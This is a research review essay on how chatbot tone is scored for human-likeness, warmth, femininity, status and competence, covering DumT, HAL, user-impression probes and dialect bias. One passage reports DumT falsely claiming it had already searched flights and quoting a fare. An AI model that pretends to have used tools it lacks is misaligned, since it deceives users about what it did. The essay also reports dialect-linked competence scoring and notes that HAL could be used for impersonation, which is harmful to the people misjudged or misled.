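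Text length could move all five scores at once. Because each score is an average per token, the opening phrase has less influence on the score of a longer text. As an invented example, suppose the phrases add 1.2 to every answer's total for human-like tone, 2.4 for closeness and −1.8 for status. A reply of 6 tokens would score 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and a reply of 60 tokens would score 0.02, 0.04 and −0.03. The three scores would correlate perfectly although the tone never changed. The cut-off at 300 characters limits this effect because all longer answers count as equally long, but very short replies would still have scores further from zero. The word counts fit this explanation, since texts with fewer words score as more human-like, closer, more feminine and lower in status.

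*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports a length bias of this kind in the warmth score. "Just OK." scores as warmer (0.187) than "That sounds really tough." (0.124). Adding an apology and an offer to listen lowers the second reply's score to 0.091.

They also had people rate answers for empathy and checked whether the warmth score ranked pairs of answers to the same question the same way. When an empathetic and an unempathetic answer were similar in length, the score agreed with people in 51% of cases. Counting near-ties as disagreement lowered this figure, and even the best evaluator reached only 61%. When the empathetic answer was paired with a short neutral one, the warmth score usually rated the neutral one higher and agreed with people in only 12% of cases, while GPT-4o, given the same task, agreed in 99%.

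Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, since a brisk "Thank you." can be warm without being empathetic. Shi and colleagues also didn't test the other scores. But those scores may depend on length even more than warmth does, because Cheng and colleagues' comparison found word count among the most typical features for HumT, closeness, femininity and status, but not for warmth. Cheng and colleagues break the correlations down only by dataset. Computing them among texts of equal length, with questions excluded, would show how much of the pattern remains.

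### Warmth and human-likeness in people's ratings

Any errors in the scores carry over to later studies that reuse them. In the moral-advice study by Ayad and Mitra, one model scored highest for human-like tone, closeness and warmth, and another scored lowest on all three. This fits the correlations, but it would also happen if all three scores shared a bias towards short or chatty openings.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, avoided the problem by asking people to rate a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.0, to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, one of the same three levels of competence, which made nine versions. The 58 participants in this part of the experiment talked to all nine about an assigned topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and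 rated each on seven-point scales.

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, and participants felt closer to the warmer versions. Ratings of human-likeness rose by about 1.0 point from minimal to medium warmth and by 1.3 points from minimal to maximal, with no clear difference between medium and maximal. Because the researchers set the warmth themselves, the results are evidence that warmth caused these effects, which a correlation among existing texts could not show. The levelling-off suggests that ordinary friendliness is enough to keep a chatbot from seeming mechanical, and that extra friendliness adds little.

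Competence had no detectable effect on human-likeness, although it strongly increased trust. This complicates the correlation with low status, because if low status in text meant sounding less able, one might expect the incompetent versions to have seemed more human. Perhaps a modest or deferential manner makes a speaker seem human but incompetence doesn't, or perhaps the status score mostly measures questions and chat. Kadambi and colleagues did not vary status or femininity, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right. Most participants were also young (average age 21) and knew they were talking to an AI.

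### From correlation to harm

Cheng and colleagues regard the correlations as a measurement of potential harm. They argue that human-like text implies a warmth and closeness that the model does not have, because it lacks understanding and emotion. Users who believe in this warmth and closeness may trust the model too much, rely on it, or become attached to it.

The argument about stereotypes starts from an older complaint that digital assistants often combined a woman's name with a servant's role. A company can easily change a name, but the combination is harder to notice and remove if it runs through the language itself. The correlations suggest that it does, because the outputs that sound most like a person also tend to sound more feminine and lower in status. Users would then keep meeting deferential, feminine-sounding speakers and seldom a commanding one. Nobody would have mentioned gender,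 so users would have nothing to object to. Over many conversations, this could confirm an association between women and low rank that most of them already hold.

This is a coherent worry, and more troubling than a complaint about any single answer. But the evidence for its steps varies.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Human-like outputs score as closer and warmer | Measured |
| Human-like outputs score as more feminine and lower in status | Measured |
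| Readers hear these qualities in the text | Tested on a sample, with four students |
| Warmth from a language model is insincere | Philosophical argument, with citations |
| Warmth and closeness lead to overtrust and dependence | Cited work |
| Feminine, low-status language strengthens stereotypes | Cited work |

Cheng and colleagues cite a study of people who became emotionally dependent on Replika, a companion chatbot, and critical writing about feminised assistants. These sources give reason to take the harms seriously, but Cheng and colleagues did not follow users to see whether those who read more human-like text became more attached or more prejudiced.

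The paper's wording on this point has softened since a preprint, though not everywhere. The preprint said that human-like tone "reifies" harmful constructs, meaning that it makes them more real. In the published version, the hypothesis is only that the perceptions "may be harmful". But that version still makes a claim about effects on society, that human-like outputs "perpetuate existing stereotypes and reinforce societal hierarchies", and a caption still uses "reifies" for the link between femininity and low status.

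Cheng and colleagues also write that human-like tone in language models reflects the language of women and low-status groups. The gender score cannot establish this, because it measures the probability GPT-2 assigns to text after "She said", and GPT-2 learned those probabilities from web pages, where both men and women quote women. The score may therefore reflect how people expect women to sound rather than how they actually talk.

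Femininity and status share between 14% and 29% of their variation in the preference datasets, compared with about 6% on web text. A regular chatbot user would see femininity paired with low status more consistently than someone browsing the web, but hardly more than a Reddit reader, at least if the chatbot resembles those in UltraFeedback. Readers hear friendliness, deference and femininity together, even though closeness statistically accounts for most of the link. Closeness does affect the remedy, however, because a developer who wanted to break the link would have to make conversational answers less deferential, not merely less feminine.

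### Do chatbots sound feminine and servile on average?

A correlation describes how outputs differ from one another, but not whether their scores are high or low overall. Suppose all of a chatbot's answers had status scores between 0.1 and 0.3, so that even the lowest-scoring answer resembled a command more than a plea. The most human-like answers could still be the ones near 0.1, and the correlation could still be −0.80, without the chatbot being servile.

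Cheng and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with people's answers to the same questions. On the per-token scale, ChatGPT's answers were 4% less human-like, 6% less close, 3% less warm and 1% less feminine than people's, and 4% higher in status. In a second collection, of persuasive arguments on matched prompts, the models' text was about 1% less human-like, less close and less warm than people's, with no significant difference in femininity or status.

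By this standard, chatbots sound slightly more authoritative than people and no more feminine. If low-status feminine language harms readers in proportion to how much of it they read, someone who asks ChatGPT a question instead of asking another person would be marginally better off.

Compared with the web text in C4, however, model outputs were about 1% more human-like and less than half a percent more feminine. Their status was also about 1% higher, even though a more human-like tone went with lower status within each collection. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the human-like tone comes from post-training, since models learn from web text first but end up sounding more human than it does. That is plausible, but web pages also differ from model outputs in that they are rarely replies to someone's question.

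The right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. People's answers are the natural standard for someone who would otherwise have asked on a forum, while web text is closer for someone who would have used a reference site. We learn little from either comparison about a user who would not have asked anybody and now spends an hour a day talking to a chatbot.

The models in these comparisons are also old, and companies have changed their chatbots' manner many times since. The older models also differed from each other. GPT-4 scored about 1% less human-like and less close than Claude 2.1, and 1% higher in status. Ayad and Mitra found that four newer models all scored above zero for closeness and warmth, but they did not measure status or gender and had no human answers for comparison.

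## DumT: training a model to sound less human

People tend to prefer chatbot answers that sound less human. Cheng and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt in the five preference datasets where human-like tone is linked to closeness, femininity and low status. The preferred answers had lower average HumT in every dataset, by 4% in PRISM, 2% in SHP and 1% in the other three. This surprised researchers who had assumed that users want chatbots to sound human, and it led Cheng and colleagues to build DumT, which uses HumT to train a model to sound less human.

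In PRISM, where the gap is widest, preferred answers averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones about 0.08. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but its figure and conclusion support this order.) People preferred less human-like answers to questions about religion, relationships, elections, pop culture and careers. For greetings, preferred replies were 3% more human-like, probably because few people want a curt reply to "hello", but the difference was not statistically significant. In LMSys, preferred answers scored lower on all ten topics, though the difference for mathematics was not significant.

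Cheng and colleagues compared people in PRISM by race, gender, age and familiarity with language models, and found no significant differences in how much they liked a human-like tone.

Two of the five datasets provide little evidence of what people want from a chatbot, because a model graded the answers in UltraFeedback and people wrote the answers in SHP. The chatbot answers in the other three datasets come from models from 2024 or earlier, some of them very weak by today's standards.

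### Tone or quality?

Because those models were weak, the less human-like answer was often the better one. When asked how to make some code asynchronous, Llama-13B replied "No problem, I can help you with that!" and Claude v1 explained how to do it. When asked its age, Dolly claimed to be 30, while Koala replied that it was an AI. A weak model that chats instead of answering will score high on HumT and lose the vote, even if the voter has no opinion about tone.

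Cheng and colleagues partly accept this. They write that signals of preference such as quality and clarity are strongly negatively correlated with human-likeness, and they consider low information density hard to separate from a human-like tone. This may be true of pleasantries, because they take up space, but a full answer contains the same information with or without "Happy to help!" in front of it, so one could compare the two versions. The preference datasets rarely contain such pairs, and Cheng and colleagues did not adjust for the answer's length or for which model wrote it.

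Length is a particular worry because it could affect both votes and HumT scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a bias among human raters towards longer answers even when quality is equal, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that model rankings on Chatbot Arena changed after adjusting for length and formatting. Short replies tend to get HumT scores further from zero, so if voters favour long answers, the winners will have lower HumT for that reason too.

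The preference for a less human tone may not hold for newer models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to classify the tone of chatbots' answers in later Chatbot Arena votes, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of match-ups. One very positive answer opens by calling a question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful", which should score high on HumT. However, cheerfulness is not the same as human-like tone, and the analysis cautions that cheerful answers may also be better ones. Length also mattered far more than tone in its regression (a coefficient of 0.24, against 0.03 for a very positive tone).

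### How direct preference optimisation works

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind DumT, training starts with two copies of the same model. One copy stays fixed as a reference, and the other changes. For each pair of answers, the training program computes how much more or less probable each answer has become in the changing copy than it was in the reference. It then adjusts the changing copy to widen the gap in favour of the preferred answer:

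m = β × [ log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)) ]

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the changing copy gives an answer after the prompt, and π₀ is the same probability for the reference. The constant β controls how strongly a given change in probability counts. Training lowers the loss by raising m.

At the start, both copies are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training with β = 0.1 makes the preferred answer 20 times as probable as before and the rejected one a twentieth as probable, m rises to 0.1 × log 400, or about 0.60, and the loss falls to about 0.44.

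However, the loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred answer became half as probable and the rejected one fell to 1/800 of its old probability, the ratio would again be 400 and the loss would be the same. DPO can therefore make even the preferred answers less likely, a side effect that researchers call likelihood displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to pairs whose two answers are very similar.

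The formula has no term for tone, so a developer who wants to change a model's tone has to choose pairs of answers that differ in tone. The model will also learn any other differences between the preferred and rejected answers, such as length or accuracy.

### Five hundred pairs

Cheng and colleagues took prompts and answers from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys, removed duplicates and unsafe material, and set aside a tenth of the data for testing. From the rest they randomly drew 500 pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT. To produce DumT, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on these pairs for about three hours on one graphics processor. As a control, they trained the same model on 500 random pairs, ignoring HumT. The control is important because training on any preferred answers might make a model less human-like. The control model did become less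 human-like, but DumT's answers to the 3,565 test prompts had significantly lower HumT than those of either the control or the base model.

Asking a model for a different tone worked less well. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be "less human-like but still natural", the rewrites were either stilted or hardly changed, and average HumT did not fall significantly.

To check whether DumT had damaged the model, they used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The score is the share of prompts for which the model rates the better answer higher, so guessing would score about 0.50.

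| Test | Base model | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Easy chat questions | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Chat with an answer to a similar but different prompt | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Answering harmless requests that look dangerous | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that DumT preserves performance, but RewardBench tests whether a model can distinguish good answers from bad ones, not whether it writes good answers. The overall scores appear to improve modestly, but the base model's 0.65 probably comes from a different scoring procedure. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scores a DPO-trained model by how much training raised or lowered the probability of each answer relative to the reference model, and a model without that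 training has nothing to compare with. The base model may instead have been asked to act as a judge, but Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they scored it. The comparison between DumT and the control is safer, and shows a gain of only 0.03, or 0.02 by the paper's detailed table, which gives the control 0.68.

Even that gain may come from selecting the best of several versions. Cheng and colleagues trained 15 versions of DumT, varying the number of pairs and the minimum difference in HumT, and reported the one that combined low HumT with the best RewardBench score. Three versions scored 0.70, and the other twelve scored between 0.50 and 0.66, lower than any of the controls.

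DumT's oddest result is its collapse on easy chat questions, where it favoured the right answer on only 12 of 100 items. Each item compares an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Cheng and colleagues explain that the better chat answers tend to be more human-like, with openings such as "Sure, I can help with that!" However, the control fell to 0.22 without any selection for tone, so tone can account for at most the further drop from 22 correct items to 12. Length may explain some of the rest. If training makes most text a little less probable, the probability of a long answer falls more than that of a short one, and GPT-4 Turbo usually writes longer answers than Alpaca.

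Style also affects the items on which both trained models improved. In the mathematical subset, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong solutions and almost none of the correct ones, so a model could do well there without knowing any mathematics, just by avoiding "I". Cheng and colleagues note this flaw in the benchmark, which makes a high score poor evidence of ability, including for DumT.

The paper gives too little attention to the last row of the table, which covers harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The control did as well as the base model on these, while DumT fell to chance. Perhaps many of the less human-like answers in the training pairs contained disclaimers such as "I am an AI and do not have...", and DumT learned to favour these along with an impersonal tone.

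### What readers thought of DumT

Cheng and colleagues also asked 492 people in the United States to choose between answers from DumT and the base model. They used 500 prompts for which DumT's answer was clearly less human-like. About 30% of the test prompts met this condition. Three people judged each pair of answers. The majority preferred DumT's answer in 40% of the pairs and the base model's in 36%, and the rest were undecided.

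If readers had no preference, a gap this large would still occur about three times in ten. This study doesn't replicate the preference for a less human tone, although the paper says it does. It does suggest that readers didn't mind the change much. DumT did best on PRISM prompts (44% to 35%) and had almost no lead on UltraFeedback prompts (38% to 37%).

Participants who chose the base model called it friendly, personable, casual and engaging, and one found its answer "less robotic". Those who chose DumT often said it got to the point. DumT left out openings such as "What a timely and important question!" and sometimes gave more detail.

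Other participants objected when the model expressed feelings that a machine cannot have. A parent had asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, and the base model began by saying how sorry it was. One participant disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry". That participant was judging a response to somebody else's question, and many grieving parents might feel differently.

An answer with an impersonal tone can still be deceptive. Asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna, the base model wrote that it would use a flight search engine. DumT wrote that it had already searched, and quoted a fare of €69.99. Llama-3-8B-Instruct cannot look up flights by itself, so DumT's answer was arguably more deceptive, but a participant preferred it because it was less wordy.

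### Does DumT change femininity, status or warmth?

To reduce social harm, DumT would have to do more than lower HumT scores. It would have to make the model sound less feminine or subservient to weaken a stereotype, and less warm or close to reduce emotional dependence. Cheng and colleagues do not report scores for any of these qualities in DumT's answers.

The reported differences in the preference data are uneven. Preferred answers in PRISM were 6% less close than rejected ones and 5% higher in status, but only 1% less feminine and 1% less warm. In the other four datasets, the differences in femininity and warmth round to zero. Training on preferred answers would therefore probably change closeness and status more than femininity. Choosing pairs by HumT should add to the effect on femininity, because HumT and femininity scores correlate, but a correlation among existing answers doesn't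 establish how far training will move either score.

Anyone with the released code could settle this by scoring the test answers with SocioT. A rise in status could have a drawback, though, because a chatbot that sounds less servile may also sound more authoritative, and people could then trust it more than they should.

### Training a model to sound more human

*HAL* uses the same training method to make a model sound more human, but its idea of what sounds human is very different. Its 32 traits come from 557 games of the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *HAL* uses only the 16 most important traits for training. The trait with the largest weight is keeping replies brief and casual. Lowercase texting, small typos and occasional impatience also count as human.

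The researchers then had several models play patients talking to a doctor, scored the conversations, and formed 7,175 pairs in which the more human-like conversation counted as preferred. They used DPO to train seven models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and all seven models' scores improved.

In one test, 69 participants played doctors and chatted with two simulated patients at a time. Over 326 comparisons, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a 61.8% win rate for seeming more human, compared with 53.6% for the untrained version and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. (A "likely" choice counted as a partial win.) The eight-point improvement over the untrained version is promising but uncertain, because the researchers give no significance test for it.

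Participants decided which patient seemed more human, not which they liked better, and the two judgments can differ. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners judged synthetic voices more human-like than a human actor's only 19% of the time on average, but preferred them 36% of the time.

In the *HAL* study, 17 of the 55 participants who explained their decisions mentioned excessive politeness or formality as a sign of AI. "Hello! How can I help you?" might therefore strike them as typical of a chatbot, although it resembles speech and should get a positive HumT score. This weakens the link between sounding human and sounding warm or subservient. A model trained to be curt and make typos could pass for a person without sounding warm or subservient, so a developer could make a chatbot more human-like by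 one measure and less so by the other. *HAL* concedes that others could use its method for impersonation and manipulation, and that it offers no direct way to prevent this.

### Human-like design in different countries

Neither DumT nor *HAL* provides evidence on how a chatbot's human-likeness affects its users. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) at Google Research tested some of these effects in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer a more human-like AI.

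That probably doesn't contradict the preference for low HumT, because the participants seem to have had something else in mind. When they explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. Someone can want a chatbot to follow a conversation better and still be annoyed by phrases like "What a great question!"

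The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, who knew throughout that they were talking to an AI. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues independently varied the chatbot's design (including a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times) and its sociability (warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions). On a five-point scale, participants rated the chatbot with both the design features and the sociability 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version. Each alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

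To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any share to the chatbot. The points sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). They wrote a quarter of a standard deviation more messages to the most human-like version, but that version also wrote more, which may have prolonged the conversations.

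The null result on trust is fairly strong, since the researchers could rule out even a small average effect. But the game measures whether people expect a chatbot to share money, which is quite different from believing its medical advice. The chats were also deliberately trivial.

Results differed by country. In Brazil, the human-like versions made people more eager to use the chatbot again and more willing to see it as a friend, and people reported trusting it more. In Japan, a human-like design without the added sociability had the opposite effect on all three. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. Of these 108 comparisons, about five would look significant by chance alone. They had also planned to register their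 analysis in advance, but because of an upload problem, the plan was not on record before they collected the data.

The Brazilian and Japanese results may therefore not hold up individually, but they are a reason not to assume that DumT would affect everyone the way it affected American raters. The experiment changed warmth, informality and visual design together and did not vary femininity or status, so it can't show which part of a human-like manner matters. The chats lasted four or five minutes, which is too short to show how people's liking for a chatbot changes over weeks of use.

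## Measuring competence in text and in models' impressions of users

Cheng and colleagues gave up on measuring competence because a text's topic interfered with the measurement. Measuring it directly is also hard because readers of the same sentence often disagree about how competent it makes somebody seem. They disagree less about warmth. Language models also do worse on competence than on warmth when they judge a sentence, but not when they judge a whole group by its name.

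Some of these researchers measured how a text or a model portrays other people, and others measured what a model infers about its user. None of them studied how competent a chatbot itself sounds. A chatbot that keeps portraying a group as incompetent may teach its readers a stereotype. If a chatbot infers that a user is incompetent, it may give that user a worse answer, and the user would not see the better one that someone else received.

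### Scoring words

A simple way to score a text is to count the words that suggest warmth or competence. For *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) had people rate about 26,000 English words from −3 to 3 for trustworthiness and, separately, for sociability. A word's warmth is whichever score is further from zero. "Uplifting", for example, scores 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth is 3. To test reliability, Mohammad repeatedly split each word's ratings into two random halves. The halves' average scores correlated at 0.94 or higher, so new raters would probably produce much the same list. The downloadable version, described in *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2025), also covers about 5,000 phrases.

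The list also includes competence scores, but Mohammad took these from an older lexicon of dominance, which is closer to power than to ability. For example, "hitman" and "impunity" count as high in competence, and "bedridden" and "underfed" count as low, although a bedridden person can still be a skilled engineer. A competence score from this list therefore partly measures status, as does Cheng and colleagues' replacement for competence.

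Mohammad tried the list on X posts by people in the United States and Canada. The warmth score for a term such as "wife" or "son" is the percentage of high-warmth words in posts that mention it minus the percentage of low-warmth words. The competence score is calculated the same way. Terms for men tended to appear with more competence words and terms for women with more warmth words, although "grandfather" had the highest warmth score of all.

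Posts containing "I" or "me" scored low for competence, while posts containing "you" scored high. Mohammad connects this with earlier findings that people in low-status positions say "I" more. Text with a human-like tone also typically uses "I", so the result gives some independent support to the link between human-like tone and low status. However, the result comes from averages over many posts, and Mohammad warns against judging any single sentence by its words.

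### Scoring sentences

Word lists miss sarcasm and syntax, so Ayesh and colleagues had people rate whole sentences. Their dataset, W&C-Sent, contains 1,633 pairs, each made up of a sentence and its target, the person or group it concerns. About 70% of the pairs concern Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or Barack Obama, and the rest concern women, religious people, atheists or environmentalists. For both warmth and competence, four to seven people rated how the writer seemed to see the target, on a scale from −3 to +3.

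Ayesh and colleagues' instructions for raters include an example post whose writer insults Clinton, accuses her of hiding her emails and lying to people's faces, and asks who would want a long-term relationship with her. The researchers score the post −3 for trust, −2 for sociability and +2 for competence. They reason that hiding and lying take planning, so the writer portrays Clinton as someone who acts deliberately and gets results. Their definition of competence covers power, control and influence as well as ability, and they tell raters that a villain or dictator can be highly competent.

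A rater could reasonably object that the writer thinks Clinton is unfit to be president. Even the instructions sometimes allow more than one score. For a joke that compares a cat's stubbornness to Trump's, they give −1 for competence but treat 0 as equally valid.

| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between random halves of the raters | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
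| Best accuracy of a program, seven levels | 43% | 46% | 36% |
| Best accuracy of a program, three levels | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Correlation of the fine-tuned classifier with the ratings | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale as kappa, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. At 0.30, one person's competence rating poorly predicts another person's. Averaging ratings makes them more reliable. Each random half contains only two or three raters, so the usual correction, 2r / (1 + r), is used to estimate the reliability of the full averages, which is about 0.86 for trust, 0.81 for sociability and 0.72 for competence. The competence scores are therefore usable for comparing large groups of sentences, but are weak evidence about any single sentence.

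Raters often disagreed about the direction of a judgment, not just its strength. In 251 cases they split equally between high and low, and almost half of these cases concerned competence. One reason may be that the definition covers both ability and power, and a sentence can easily present someone as having one without the other. Another may be that writers rarely comment on competence directly. When a writer calls a politician a liar, for example, the reader has to infer what that implies about skill.

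### Can a program reproduce the ratings?

Ayesh and colleagues gave the same task to six language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They also fine-tuned BERTweet, a much smaller model trained on tweets, on 60% of the rated pairs. No model exceeded 50% accuracy on the seven-point scale, where always guessing the most common score would be right 22% to 26% of the time. BERTweet did best on competence, with 36%. GPT-4o reached 34% and the newer GPT-5.2 only 28%. Models have improved since, but disagreement among the raters would still limit a better model's accuracy.

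Unreliable ratings limit any program's score. Even a perfect program could correlate with the averaged competence ratings at only about 0.85, the square root of 0.72. Dividing BERTweet's correlations by the limit for each quality gives roughly 0.83 for trust, 0.87 for sociability and 0.74 for competence. Competence is still the lowest, so disagreement between raters explains only part of the gap.

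More seriously, the programs may be detecting approval rather than competence. In W&C-Sent, competence correlates at 0.67 with trust and 0.68 with sociability, because people who support a politician tend to praise everything about them. For about half of the pairs, Ayesh and colleagues also had a label for whether the writer was for or against the target. That label alone correlated with competence at 0.61, close to BERTweet's 0.63 on its test sentences. The two figures come from different sets of sentences, but they suggest that a program could do almost as well just by detecting which side the writer is on.

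This would be a serious flaw in a program for checking chatbots for stereotypes. A chatbot that described housewives as lovely but helpless would express approval while portraying them as incompetent, and a program that didn't distinguish approval from competence would miss the stereotype. W&C-Sent shows how writers portray people, but not whether readers adopt those views or treat anyone differently.

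### Asking a model what it thinks of the user

A chatbot could also form something like an impression of the person writing to it. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for such impressions in three small open models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. They use "impressions" as an analogy and do not suggest that models perceive people.

They needed messages from users whose warmth and competence they knew, so they had each model write them. An instruction might ask for a message to a chatbot from a user who is "friendly and meticulous". For a caring but unintelligent user, Llama-3.1 8B wrote a badly misspelled request for help with a new laptop. Deas and McKeown used 131 traits related to warmth and 104 related to competence, in every pairing and in both orders, as well as each trait alone. With ten messages per instruction, this gives

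10 × (2 × 131 × 104 + 131 + 104) = 274,830 messages per model.

Deas and McKeown then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the user. When the question was "What is your impression of me?", the answers matched the intended warmth in 48% to 52% of cases and the intended competence in 52% to 57%, where chance would give about 50%. The models flattered nearly everybody, answering "warm" for at least 96% of the messages. When the question was about "the author of the following text" instead, accuracy rose to between 62% and 81% for warmth but only 60% to 65% for competence.

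### Linear probes

A model's polite answer may not reflect the information it has about a user. Deas and McKeown therefore examined the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a message. A language model consists of layers, and each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small separate program that takes the activations from one layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

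p(competent) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The h values are the activations, and d is their number. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe gives high probabilities to messages that the model wrote for competent users and low probabilities to the others. Deas and McKeown trained the probe on four fifths of the messages and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set once. Because the probe relies on a weighted sum of the activations, good results suggest that the layer contains the information in a simple form.

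The best probes were right in about 80% to 90% of cases for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence, making them much more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. Classifiers that used only word counts scored nearly 20 points lower on competence than on warmth. Warm messages contained words such as "hello", "could" and "wondering", while cold ones used "why" and "just" more often. Competence depended more on style, such as spelling and slang, which word counts capture poorly.

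Here too, people found competence harder to judge than warmth. Four researchers compared pairs of messages and chose the warmer or more competent one in each pair. Their choices matched the intended traits well for warmth (kappa 0.75) and less well for competence (0.60).

But these messages are exaggerated, and real users who lack ability rarely misspell so many words. The labels also come from the instructions, not from the model's judgment of a user. A probe may therefore detect how a model writes an "unintelligent" character without showing that the model uses this information when it answers a user.

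### Do users who seem competent get better answers?

To test whether the impressions matter in practice, Deas and McKeown took the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations with chatbots. They ran the probes on these messages, had the three models answer them, and used the much larger Llama-3.1 405B to grade the answers from 1 to 9. They also counted hedges and related terms, such as vague attributions and puffery, in the answers.

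| Model | Answer quality, cold / warm user | Answer quality, less / more competent user | Hedging terms per answer, less / more competent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 6.08 / 6.52 | 5.81 / 6.32 | 0.93 / 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.72 / 7.99 | 7.70 / 7.78 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.37 / 7.81 | 7.38 / 7.51 | 1.13 / 1.07 |

Users who seemed warm or competent got better answers from all three models, but the differences were small (0.08 to 0.51 points). In a regression that adjusted for message and answer length, warmth and competence were each significantly linked to answer quality in every model. The odds of a higher grade were 1.4 to 2.5 times as high at a competence probability of 1 as at 0, and 1.6 to 2.9 times as high for the same difference in warmth.

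In a similar regression, answers to users who seemed fully competent contained 50% to 69% fewer hedging terms than answers to users who seemed fully incompetent. The plain averages differed by only 5% to 29%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Warmth had no consistent relation with hedging.

If the models adapt to the user's apparent competence, people who write badly could get poorer and vaguer help, perhaps when they need help most. But the messages differed in what they asked. "Explain how vaccines work" is easier to answer well than a confused message that never asks a question, and the confused message will probably also score lower for competence. Adjusting for length doesn't solve this. A convincing experiment would send polished and clumsy versions of the same request and compare the answers.

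### African American Language

Deas and McKeown did compare versions of the same text in their study of African American Language, a variety of English that linguists associate with most, but not all, African Americans and with some other speakers. They began with 400 tweets, half in this variety and half in what they call White Mainstream English. For Llama-3.1 8B, tweets that more strongly reflected African American Language had lower probe scores for warmth (r = −0.32) and especially for competence (r = −0.52), and both correlations are highly significant. However, the two sets of tweets differed in topic and mood. Tweets in both varieties also scored low overall, perhaps because the probes were trained on messages to a chatbot rather than on tweets.

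The more controlled test compared versions of the same texts in both varieties. The African American Language versions again scored lower, slightly for warmth (t = −3.89) and much more clearly for competence (t = −24.78), with p ≤ 0.001 for both. The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, so it shows how sure we can be that a difference exists, not how large it is.

The evidence for warmth may also be weaker than it looks. Deas and McKeown ran the test across five versions of each probe. If they counted every pair of texts five times, the t values could be too large by a factor of up to √5. Dividing by √5 gives about −11 for competence, which is still highly significant, but −1.7 for warmth, which would no longer be significant.

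The difference may come from the messages used to train the probes. When asked to write as incompetent users, the models used more informal words and internet slang, such as "gonna" and "aight". Deas and McKeown note that some of this language overlaps with African American Language. A probe trained on these messages will give a low competence score to anyone who writes this way, however capable they are. This association is harmful, and the model can apply it without any information about the writer's race.

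Deas and McKeown found that African American Language goes with lower competence scores and that, in other people's messages, lower competence scores go with slightly worse answers. These findings don't show that the models gave speakers of African American Language worse answers, because they did not compare those answers. The worse answers might all follow confused questions, and a clear question in African American Language might be answered as well as any other. Deas and McKeown also cite work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues that examined decisions directly and concluded that AI makes covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect.

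### Stereotypes about 34 regions of China

A model may also judge people from their group's name alone. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models, three Chinese and three American, for their "default impression" of people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models gave scores from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits, such as friendliness, and four competence traits, such as intelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 scored people from Shanghai 3.0 for friendliness and 4.5 for capability, and people from Inner Mongolia 4.2 and 2.9.

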